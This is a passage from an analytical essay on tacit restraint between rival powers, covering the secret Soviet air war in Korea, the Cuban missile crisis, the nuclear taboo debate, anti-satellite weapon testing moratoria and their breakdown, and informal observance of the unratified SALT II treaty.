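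### The air war that both sides hid

From late 1950 until spring 1953, Soviet airmen fought Americans over Korea. The political scientist Austin Carson examines the episode in *Secret Wars* (2018), which John Schuessler reviews in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020). Schuessler reports that the Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly and to operate air defences, and that they took part in every major air battle of the period. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, though that is only one side's count. The pilots flew planes with Chinese or North Korean markings and kept away from enemy-held territory, where a crash could have exposed them.

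American eavesdroppers heard Soviet ground controllers directing Soviet pilots, so Washington soon knew that the Soviets were flying in the Korean War. "We were fighting our own little war with the Soviets," one eavesdropper recalled in a history excerpted in RallyPoint's *Korean War*. American officials also kept the Soviet role secret. According to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, former Soviet pilots and Soviet archives revealed it in the early 1990s, and declassified American documents later showed that Washington had helped hide it.

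Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited and saw two dangers. One was pressure from hawks at home. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded strikes on Soviet bases. The other was that each government might misjudge whether its enemy still wanted a limited war. A government that hides its part suggests that it does, and a rival that stays silent suggests the same. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), describes secrecy as a way to create sustainable limits in war.

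Other theories, which explain secrecy as a way to surprise an enemy or get around a public that opposes war, don't explain why the enemy would keep the secret too. Carson tested his theory on 16 interventions in four wars, from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan. In 12 of them, both the outcome and the reasons behind it fit the theory.

Schuessler noted in his review that the theory requires escalation to be so costly that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they go to great lengths to prevent it. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, pointed out that only fairly small interventions can stay hidden. China needed a huge army to save North Korea, so it could not have acted secretly however much it feared a wider war. These conditions limit how often states can manage such collusion, but neither objection undermines the evidence from Korea.

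The Korean case also changes the meaning of the rule against direct confrontation, because the superpowers did fight each other there but avoided admitting it and kept the fighting within bounds. A tacit limit can therefore survive a serious breach if both sides would rather overlook it. In Korea, this meant that the American public could not know that Soviet forces were breaking the rule.

### Cuba: one island, two readings

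In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Washington saw an intrusion into its sphere of influence, carried out in secret and against Soviet assurances. Moscow could reply that Cuba was a sovereign ally in need of protection, since the United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles the year before. It could also appeal to reciprocity, because the United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border. The two governments had never settled whether a rival's ally could lie inside one's own sphere, or whether missiles in Turkey justified missiles in Cuba. When a rule is unwritten, such a disagreement may come to light only after one side has acted.

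During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war at about one in three. Allison, who has written a book on the crisis, thinks that was a good estimate. He can easily construct fifteen paths from the actual events to war that require no further decision by either leader. In one, American forces invade Cuba and meet tactical nuclear weapons that Kennedy did not know were there. Taubman said that Moscow first allowed its commanders on the island to use these weapons, then forbade it as the crisis grew.

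Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so secrecy once again made restraint easier. Allison traces what Kennedy called "primitive rules of prudence" largely to the aftermath of this crisis, though he sees earlier signs of them. On that account, the two sides learned some of the rules by nearly going to war. Taubman believes no other Soviet leader would have put missiles in Cuba. If he is right, the rules depended heavily on who was in office.

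### Taboo or prudence?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, though neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In the records of American decisions, Tannenwald found a growing sense that using them would be abhorrent. In her view, this gave officials another reason against using nuclear weapons and also led them to see these weapons as a separate category that they eventually hardly considered using.

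Sceptics of a nuclear taboo think prudence is enough to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and its forces offered few targets that needed a nuclear weapon. Using one would also have alienated America's friends and set a precedent that other states might follow. T. V. Paul took a middle position in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describing a tradition that rests largely on concern for reputation and precedent. Press, Sagan and Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) that Americans became much more willing to support a nuclear strike on terrorists when told that it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. That is evidence against a strong taboo among the public, but presidents may feel differently.

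The dispute over the nuclear taboo matters less for two rivals that can destroy each other, because fear of retaliation is enough to explain why Washington and Moscow did not attack each other with nuclear weapons. The best evidence for a taboo comes from wars against weaker countries. A taboo also differs from tacit restraint, because a government that finds a weapon abhorrent will forgo it whatever its rival does.

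### Were the rules what kept the peace?

Besides the rules, Gaddis credited nuclear weapons and bipolarity, the division of power between only two states, which made the rivalry simpler to manage. He later thought that nuclear weapons had stabilised the Cold War but probably prolonged it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998). In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020), the political scientist John Mueller gives the main credit to a growing aversion to war. Frank Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018) uses game theory to reject, on logical and empirical grounds, Schelling's account of why the superpowers did not fight.

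Nuclear weapons and unwritten rules can both help explain why the two governments held back. Fear of nuclear war gave them a reason to stop somewhere, and the rules helped them agree on where. Without that fear, the same rules might have had little force. The Berlin blockade is a partial counterexample, because the United States avoided forcing the roads open even though the Soviet Union could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet nuclear test.

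Luck is harder to dismiss. If Allison is right about Cuba, that crisis would have led to war about one time in three under the same rules and with the same weapons. Gaddis himself expected a more severe test of the rules if one of the powers declined, since a great power that sees itself declining may act desperately. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after his essay without a war between the superpowers, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy so thoroughly that the peaceful ending may owe more to him than to the rules.

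### Could the long peace be chance?

Statisticians have asked whether the peace is unusual enough to need an explanation. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. It defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

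Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed. He kept the starting date of every war and drew its size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. Sixty-two per cent of these histories included a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. A stretch as quiet as the long peace is therefore quite ordinary even if the risk has not changed. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, it would take about a century after 2003 to distinguish the pattern from chance.

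The political scientist Bear Braumoeller said in the Page 99 Test (2019) that he had hoped to show that conflict was in decline. Instead, he concluded in his book *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars between states had become neither more nor less frequent since 1816, as Reiter (2020) reports in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*. Braumoeller also counted about two general wars among the great powers per century over the past five centuries. At that rate, or about 2 per cent a year, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years. He acknowledged in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* that states began fewer conflicts once the Cold War ended, but because that improvement came when the rivalry stopped, it is not evidence that the rules had made the rivalry safer.

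Other statisticians do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts in the pattern of deaths without choosing dates in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, whether they counted deaths in absolute numbers or relative to world population. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, identified 1950 as the most likely turning point.

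Clauset asks whether an unchanging world could have produced the record of wars, while Fagan and Nygård's teams ask whether a change fits it better. With so few large wars, the answer to both can be yes, and Clauset accepts that he cannot rule out a modest change. Even a proven break around 1950 would not identify the cause, because nuclear weapons, the two blocs and the unwritten rules all appeared within a few years of each other. The statistics also cover wars all over the world, most of which were not between great powers. Researchers also disagree about the data. The standard list omits the Soviet part in Korea, which Reiter and his colleagues count as an interstate war. The case for the rules therefore depends on episodes such as the Korean air war, where documents show that both governments acted to preserve a limit.

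### Who paid for the spheres

Gaddis acknowledged, in a passage quoted in a Foreign Affairs essay, that nobody had designed the post-war system and that it took no account of justice. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the 1956 uprising, and some 200,000 fled the country. The West did not intervene then, or in 1968 when Czechoslovakia lost its reforms. Etzioni notes that Washington, for its part, supported authoritarian governments as long as they were anti-communist.

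Some weaker states gained from being in a sphere of influence. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) point out that a liberal order grew up inside the American bloc. They also argue that the older American sphere in Latin America had helped protect newly independent states from European reconquest, though it subjected them to American dominance. The heaviest losses came in countries where the superpowers competed through local allies. Millions of people died in Korea and Vietnam, in wars that both superpowers took care to keep away from their own territory.

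## Why did restraint on anti-satellite weapons hold for a time and then break?

The United States and the Soviet Union both built weapons to destroy satellites, but neither used one against the other. After 1985, no country shot down one of its own satellites as a test until China did so in 2007. That makes this an awkward precedent for tacit restraint between Washington and Beijing.

These weapons come in two main forms. A direct-ascent weapon flies straight up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite as the satellite passes. A co-orbital weapon enters orbit and then closes in on its target.

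### How spy satellites became acceptable

In the 1950s it was unclear whether a country could legally send a camera into orbit over its rivals. Flying a spy plane over them clearly violated their sovereignty, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, describe how the Eisenhower administration tried to set a precedent for satellites. It chose to launch a scientific satellite first, in an orbit that would not cross the Soviet Union, although a military one would have been ready sooner.

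In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which crossed many countries without their permission. One of Eisenhower's advisers remarked that Moscow had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". After the U-2 incident, French President Charles de Gaulle asked Khrushchev about cameras on the Soviet satellite passing over France. Khrushchev answered that he objected to aeroplanes, not satellites. Other Soviet officials continued to denounce both. But the Soviet Union began flying its own spy satellites in 1962, and in 1963 it dropped its demand that the United Nations ban them.

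In 1972, the SALT I agreements added written protection by barring each side from interfering with the national technical means, including satellites, that the other used to check compliance. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the ban protected satellites that monitored the agreements but not those that supported troops in battle, and both governments remained free to build and test weapons against either kind.

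### The first weapons

In 1959 an American bomber launched a missile that passed within 20 miles of a satellite. Early guidance systems were not much more accurate than that, so the first working interceptors carried nuclear warheads, which could also disable the attacker's own satellites. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific and disabled six satellites, four of them American. A year later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in space.

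The United States nevertheless stationed nuclear-armed interceptors on Kwajalein Atoll in 1963 and on Johnston Island in 1964, mainly in case the Soviets put bombs into orbit, which they never did. The Air Force formally retired the Johnston Island system in 1975.

The Soviet co-orbital weapon approached a satellite and exploded, spraying it with shrapnel. When Moscow began testing it in 1968, an American interagency group judged that the tests were probably a limited probe of American restraint rather than a drive to build a serious weapon. The Nixon administration therefore kept its own research small, on the understanding that it would do more if the Soviets did. The Soviet tests stopped in 1971, though probably not because of American restraint.

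Washington may have missed a chance at a treaty by relying on informal restraint. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, believed that the two governments could have banned anti-satellite weapons in 1972, along with most missile defences. Soviet officials told him a decade later that they would have eagerly agreed, but had felt too far behind to propose it. Gallagher and Sankaran report that the Nixon administration never raised the idea because it did not want to give up weapons that might become more attractive later.

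### A moratorium that Congress matched

The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976. The Ford administration responded by speeding up work on a small heat-seeking device that would destroy a satellite by colliding with it. The Air Force later designed a version for launch from an F-15 fighter. Jimmy Carter continued this work and proposed negotiations. Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The Soviets suspended their tests during the talks, and the two sides agreed on some basic points, such as not attacking each other's satellites in peacetime.

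The talks stalled partly because the two programmes were at different stages. The United States considered the Soviet weapon operational, while the potentially better American one had never flown. A permanent test ban would have left the United States behind. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the talks did not resume, and the Soviet Union tested again from 1980 to 1982.

In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others refrained. Since the Soviet weapon worked from orbit, this amounted to a moratorium on testing it. Andropov also offered to scrap existing systems. The Reagan administration declined to match the moratorium. It told Congress in March 1984 that it had found no further limit on space weapons that served American interests. It argued that compliance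 would be hard to verify, and that some Soviet satellites were a threat because they helped find targets for Soviet weapons.

Many members of Congress disagreed. For the 1985 budget year, Congress allowed tests against objects in space only if the president certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits. It also capped the tests at three. Reagan signed the certification on 20 August 1985, and on 13 September an F-15 launched a missile that destroyed an ageing American satellite.

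Moscow had threatened to end its moratorium, but it kept changing the condition. In 1983 Andropov implied that the moratorium would lapse if the United States began testing. In May 1985 a Soviet general said it would lapse if the United States completed its tests. By early September, the Soviet news agency Tass was saying that Moscow would consider itself free if the Americans tested against a target in space. The Americans then carried out such a test, and the Soviets still did not resume testing.

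In December 1985 Congress barred further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union tested first. It renewed the restriction in 1986, and the Air Force's programme ended in 1988. Supporters of the ban in Congress were reciprocating Moscow's patience after September, despite the American president's opposition. If the Soviets had carried out their threat, the condition for a ban would have disappeared.

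### Why a limit on tests?

A limit on testing was much easier to verify than a limit on owning weapons. The Soviet interceptor flew on a rocket that looked like an ordinary long-range missile, so Americans could not have told the two apart without inspecting them. Tests took place in space, where both sides tracked each other's satellites. At a workshop described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Arms Control in Space* (1984), specialists agreed that a reliable new weapon would need many tests and that the other side would probably detect some of them.

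The specialists also agreed that no limit could remove the danger entirely, because other missiles and spacecraft can damage satellites too. They disagreed about how much this mattered. Supporters of a ban thought a poorly tested weapon would pose a minor threat. Opponents feared that the Soviets would cheat and that even a crude weapon might do serious harm. *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (Karas, Callaham and colleagues, 1985), which includes the chapter on negotiations, suggested combining limits with measures each country could take alone to protect its satellites. A government with spare or better-protected satellites can misjudge its rival for a while without suffering serious harm.

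### Did they hold back, or did they just not want the weapons?

One explanation for the restraint is that both sides needed their satellites. The political scientist James Clay Moltz argues that the superpowers gradually accepted limits on weapons in return for safe access to space, which they used for purposes such as reconnaissance and warning of attack. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had similarly opposed developing anti-satellite weapons because satellites mattered far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could learn most of what it wanted from American magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

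If dependence on satellites explains restraint, the country that needs them more should hold back more. That fits the 1970s, when the United States stopped testing and the Soviet Union only paused. It also fits the Soviet Union's growing interest in limits as it used space more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) estimated that each country had about 100 active military and related satellites and relied on them about equally.

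The United States depended on satellites more than ever by the late 1970s, yet it became more interested in anti-satellite weapons, partly because Soviet radar satellites might track its aircraft carriers. In 1985 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, described the problem as a paradox. If a ban made satellites safe, both sides would be tempted to launch more threatening ones, and each would then want weapons to destroy the other's. A country that depends on satellites has more to lose if they are attacked, which also makes them a more attractive target for its rival.

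A more sceptical explanation is that there was little restraint because neither side much wanted the weapons. The Space Review's *Blunt arrows* (2005) makes this case for the United States. The Johnston Island missiles could reach only some orbits, and the Air Force stored them in California, so it would have had to fly them to the island before use. When a hurricane damaged the site in 1972, the Pentagon decided the system was not worth the cost of keeping. The estimated cost of the F-15 weapon rose from $500 million to $5.3 billion by 1985, a sum that included 48 aircraft and 112 missiles, and Air Force generals had other uses for the planes. In a secret directive of October 1986, Reagan admitted that support for the weapon had eroded because of its "relatively high cost and limited capability".

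The specialists at the 1984 workshop also thought that neither side's weapon posed a severe military threat. Both weapons could reach only low orbits, and many important American satellites were far higher. An attacker might also have to wait hours for a target to come within range.

Because anti-satellite weapons had low value, the two countries gave up little by holding back, which probably explains most of the quiet in the early 1970s. Low value is not a full explanation, however, because American decisions also depended on Soviet weapons. The same article in The Space Review concludes that the existence of an enemy weapon was often the decisive factor. The United States let its only interceptor lapse and approved a replacement only after Soviet testing resumed. Reagan's directive also required the American programme to continue with better technology. Low value explains less about the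 years after 1985, when Congress stopped tests that the administration wanted to carry out.

Fear of debris is a weaker explanation for restraint during the Cold War. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais showed that fragments from one collision in orbit could cause further collisions, which might eventually make some orbits unusable. At orbital speed, even a fragment a few millimetres wide can disable a satellite. A government worried about this would avoid smashing satellites but might still build weapons. The warning came too late to explain the pause of the early 1970s, and in 1985 the Air Force destroyed a satellite in a test over the objections of NASA scientists, leaving 285 pieces large enough to track. The Pentagon adopted its first guidelines on limiting debris within a year or so of the test, so the fear may have done more to prolong the restraint than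 to start it.

Domestic politics explains the congressional ban, but Soviet leaders faced no comparable pressure from a legislature. American experts disagreed about Soviet motives. Some saw the Soviet proposals as propaganda, while others thought Moscow wanted to prevent an American lead or obstruct Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. A freeze in 1983 would also have suited the Soviet Union because it had already tested its weapon. These motives make the Soviet moratorium less generous, but they don't explain why Moscow kept it after the American test.

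### How the limit broke

In January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its old weather satellites, at an altitude where debris can stay in orbit for centuries. Three other countries have since destroyed satellites of their own.

| Date | Country | Approximate altitude | Fragments tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Over 500 km | 285 |
| January 2007 | China | 850 km | 3,527 |
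| February 2008 | United States | 240 km | 174 |
| March 2019 | India | 283 km | About 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | About 1,500 |

Gallagher and Steinbruner think that the rules for space worked reasonably well when two countries had most of the capabilities, both cared chiefly about stable nuclear deterrence, and satellites gave only passive support to armed forces. All this had changed by 2007. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used satellites to follow Iraqi units and aim weapons. China had far fewer satellites, and its forces relied on them much less. In a war between the two countries, anti-satellite weapons could therefore be very useful to China but of little use to the United States.

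The repeated game shows why the old limit did not carry over to countries with few satellites. With the payoffs used earlier (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1), holding back is rational for a government that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. If a country has few satellites and so loses little from a mutual race, *P* might be 2.8, and the required weight rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.8), or about 0.91. Threatening to answer its test with more tests does little to deter such a country, even if it is fairly patient. A limit on AI between the United States and China could fail in the same way if a third country reached the frontier and had less to fear from a race.

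Some American legislators had foreseen that a third country might test. In 1984 the House voted to bar tests until the Soviet Union tested, and then accepted an amendment from Al Gore that would also have lifted the ban if any other foreign power tested. The final law dropped this approach.

Besides China's lower dependence, another plausible cause is that the United States had stopped offering restraint in return. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and its 2006 space policy opposed any new legal limit on its use of space. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, hoped that overwhelming American superiority would dissuade other countries from competing at all. Beijing therefore had little reason to think that holding back would bring it any benefit. The Chinese military may also have acted without the foreign ministry's informed support, in which case nobody may have properly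 considered the diplomatic consequences.

The later cases fit the dependence argument less well. The United States relied on satellites more than any other country when it shot down a failing satellite in 2008. It said the satellite carried toxic fuel that might reach the ground, and denied that it was responding to China. It chose a low altitude to limit the debris, as India did in its 2019 test, but some fragments from both interceptions flew much higher. India probably wanted to show China that it could retaliate. Russia's 2021 test endangered its own cosmonauts on the International Space Station and sent debris through the orbits of at least 50 working Russian satellites. A government with something to lose in space may still test, particularly when it wants to demonstrate a weapon.

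### The 2022 pledge and weapons in orbit

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct any more destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same pledge, including Canada, Japan, Britain and every member of the European Union. None of those 36 had destroyed a satellite, so most of them gave up little by promising. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to refrain from such tests. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

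The American pledge also gave up fairly little. The United States had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it kept the missile-defence interceptors that gave it this ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban on tests that create debris would serve every country that uses space. That may be right, but China and Russia have preferred a ban on weapons stationed in space, which they proposed in a 2008 draft treaty and revised in 2014. The United States objected that the draft did not deal with direct-ascent weapons and lacked a means of verification. Each side has proposed a limit that leaves out weapons the other worries about.

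The American pledge does not cover weapons in orbit, and it is easier to reverse than the 1985 restriction. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, published in October 2026, notes that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 but has never written this restraint into law. A president could therefore abandon the policy without asking Congress.

Competition has moved into orbit. In March 2025 an American general said that Chinese satellites were "practicing dogfighting" in space. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that Meink gave no details, so they may be jammers or other devices that do not smash their targets. Two days later Russia said there was still time to stop an arms race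 in space, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). The United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming that treaty, and China abstained.

On 1 December 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that China had recently tested a weapon in space (Associated Press, *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon*, 2026). Anonymous sources told Reuters that the test took place in October and left no dangerous debris, and one described the weapon as part of a system for hitting satellites with a missile or projectile (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). If that account is accurate, China avoided the kind of damage it caused in 2007 while still developing a weapon. Asked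 about the test, President Trump said that the United States tests weapons in space too.

Governments may also find it harder to follow what their rivals are doing. *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 3 December 2026) described Moscow's decision as a violation of a 50-year-old agreement. Other countries can still track Russian satellites with radar and telescopes, but this does not always reveal what a satellite is for.

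## How did both sides observe the SALT II limits without ratifying them?

The United States and the Soviet Union had a full treaty text to follow for long-range nuclear forces, unlike for anti-satellite weapons. SALT II never entered into force, but both governments kept to most of its numerical limits for nearly seven years, until the United States deliberately exceeded one in November 1986.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited launchers (missile silos, submarine missile tubes and bombers) rather than warheads. Its main limits covered missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* explained in 1986 that each side could have 820 launchers for such missiles on land, and 1,200 on land and at sea combined. The limit was 1,320 when bombers carrying cruise missiles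 were included. A separate ceiling on all long-range missiles and bombers began at 2,400 and was due to fall to 2,250 in 1981.

The Senate never voted on the treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked senators on 3 January 1980 to delay considering it. Reagan later said the treaty had already been heading for defeat. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter promised in 1980 to keep to the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a matching statement.

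### "Not undercutting" a treaty

Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed" when he ran for president in 1980. But in May 1982, shortly before new talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, he promised not to undercut it "as long as the Soviet Union exercised equal restraint", as he put it in a later statement (Reagan Library, 1986). Officials called this political commitment "interim restraint" because they meant it to last only until a new treaty.

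The US policy of observing the limits continued past the treaty's expiry date of 31 December 1985. Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, said the policy would stay in place until the administration said otherwise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

The administration avoided saying that it was complying with SALT II. In *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*, issued in April, Speakes (1986) insisted that the United States had dismantled a submarine "not to comply or abide by" the treaty but to give Moscow time to join in mutual restraint. This wording let Reagan observe the limits without endorsing a treaty he had campaigned against. It also left unclear which of the treaty's provisions each side had promised to respect.

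### A submarine for a submarine

By 1985 the United States had almost reached the limit of 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles. Each new Trident submarine carried 24, and each older Poseidon submarine 16. To stay within the limit, the Navy had to dismantle old submarines as new ones began sea trials. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, described these replacements in several declassified memoranda, each published as *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*.

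| Date | New American weapon | What the United States gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The seventh Trident submarine, *Alaska* (24 missiles) | The Poseidon submarine *Sam Rayburn* (16 missiles) | Within the limits |
| Mid-1986 | The eighth Trident submarine, *Nevada* (24 missiles) | Two Poseidon submarines (32 missiles) | Within the limits |
| 28 November 1986 | The 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles | Nothing | Above the limit of 1,320 |

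The treaty's counting rules made these trades clear to both sides. A submarine counted until a shipyard had cut it apart, even if the crew had unloaded its missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday* noted. The Soviet Union could therefore use its national technical means to check American compliance. When the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, suggested putting old submarines in dry dock instead of scrapping them, the secretary of state, George Shultz, answered that this would still be a violation.

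This fits Schelling's view that numerical limits usually need a written agreement. Without one, the two governments would have had to settle through their actions whether an unarmed submarine in dry dock still counted.

### Allies, Congress and cost

In June 1985 Reagan's advisers gave him five options for responding to alleged Soviet violations. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or scrapping the old weapons would make little difference to the outcome of a war, as long as the modernisation programme went ahead. He considered the choice largely political, according to *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Shultz wanted to keep the limits, while Weinberger wanted to replace them with restraint the United States would define for itself. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that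 he did not yet have the answer.

A week later Reagan decided to dismantle the submarine *Sam Rayburn* and promised "appropriate and proportionate" responses to Soviet violations. The Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT* observed that he had accepted the tougher language some advisers wanted but not the accompanying actions.

Reagan's advisers had the same argument again in April 1986, before the *Nevada*'s sea trials. Vessey's successor, Admiral William Crowe, called the competing proposals "a wash" in military terms, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that under SALT II "we will come up on this decision every year". This is a weakness of informal restraint, because Reagan had to decide whether to keep the limits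 each time a major new weapon was ready, whereas a government can leave a treaty in force without reconsidering it.

Poindexter advised Reagan to scrap the two Poseidon submarines on schedule. He argued that abandoning the limits without a strong military reason would make it much harder to win help from Congress and the allies. The administration needed Congress to pay for new missiles and European governments to support American missiles on their territory. Money mattered less. Dismantling a submarine cost $20–22 million, holding it in reserve for a year cost $23 million, and overhauling it would cost $167 million. Poindexter also thought the military would probably retire the submarines in any case.

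On 27 May Reagan ordered their retirement but said that future decisions would depend on the Soviet threat, not on SALT. The United States would exceed the 1,320 limit late that year unless Moscow took "constructive steps". Some officials doubted that this apparent incentive could work. In *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson had warned Vice President George H. W. Bush in April that the Soviets would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to return to compliance. They therefore called the American breach "a foregone conclusion".

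Poindexter later recommended waiting until near the end of the year to exceed the limits, because an earlier breach could disrupt the talks in Geneva, a possible summit, the defence budget and the congressional elections. He saw no significant military disadvantage in the delay.

### The 131st bomber

By November two more Poseidon submarines, identical to the two Reagan had retired in the spring, needed overhauls at about $170 million each. According to Poindexter, retiring them instead would save about $300 million, and dismantling them would keep the United States within SALT II.

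Reagan's advisers met on 25 November, the day Poindexter resigned over the Iran-Contra scandal. Weinberger told them that the earlier submarines were a different type, but according to the minutes, he was wrong. Shultz, who had defended the limits in April, now agreed that SALT was behind them. He asked how they would explain scrapping one pair and overhauling the other. "That isn't easy to explain," Crowe replied, according to the Office of the Historian. Crowe's military reason for keeping the submarines was that American forces could not cover enough of the less protected Soviet targets. But he said that the submarines would spend 30 months in overhaul and then contribute only modestly.

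Keeping the limit would have required little sacrifice, so politics probably mattered more. Reagan had already announced that he no longer accepted SALT II, and Weinberger warned that delay would make European complaints worse. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the White House might also be determined not to look weak during the Iran scandal.

The bomber reached its base in Texas on 28 November. In October, Congress had passed a non-binding resolution asking Reagan to stay within the limits. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had told Parliament that it was important for both sides to keep observing SALT II (Hansard, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev called the deployment a "major mistake", according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*.

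### Was Moscow cheating?

Reagan justified the breach by pointing to Soviet violations. His clearest SALT II charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile land-based missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light long-range missile, and Moscow had already chosen the SS-24. The Soviets said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13, and Tass accused Washington of presenting an old missile as a new one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. American officials replied that flight tests showed a completely different missile.

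Washington also accused the Soviets of encrypting almost all of their telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty barred deliberate concealment that hindered verification. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 227* shows that Reagan responded by secretly telling the Pentagon in May 1986 to preserve options for withholding American data.

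The Soviet Union also had more missiles and bombers than the treaty's overall ceiling allowed. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes, 1985) put the excess at 250 or more. At a Moscow news conference in December 1986, General Nikolai Chervov acknowledged that the Soviet Union had more launchers and said that neither side had carried out the planned reduction because the United States had not ratified the treaty (American government translation in JPRS, *Worldwide Report*, 1987). The informal arrangement was ambiguous on this point, since two governments can promise not to undercut an unratified treaty and still disagree about whether they must make the cuts it would have required.

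But ratification would not have settled every dispute about cheating. Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which both countries had ratified, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.

The two sides already had a place to discuss such charges, the Standing Consultative Commission. Thomas Halsted, a former official in Carter's arms control agency, wrote that the commission had resolved all 14 complaints the two governments raised in its first seven years. In *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, he accused the Reagan administration of using it only to make accusations. Weinberger had dismissed it as a carpet under which diplomats swept Soviet violations. The Soviets asked for a special session after Reagan's May announcement, and the two delegations met in July 1986 without settling the dispute.

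### What Moscow did after the breach

On 5 December 1986 the Soviet government said it would not exceed the SALT limits "for the time being". At the news conference three days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh said continued restraint would depend largely on what the United States did next. He said Washington could still dismantle other weapons to offset the bomber, but if it continued to exceed the limits, the Soviet Union would have to respond. Asked why Moscow was making such a fuss over one aircraft, he said the bomber itself had not changed the strategic balance but could open the way to further breaches.

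Moscow had shown similar patience after the American anti-satellite test of 1985. In both cases it probably hoped to influence opinion in Congress and Western Europe, and in 1986 it gave up little by waiting. Strict tit for tat would have required an immediate response, but waiting left the United States a chance to return to the limits.

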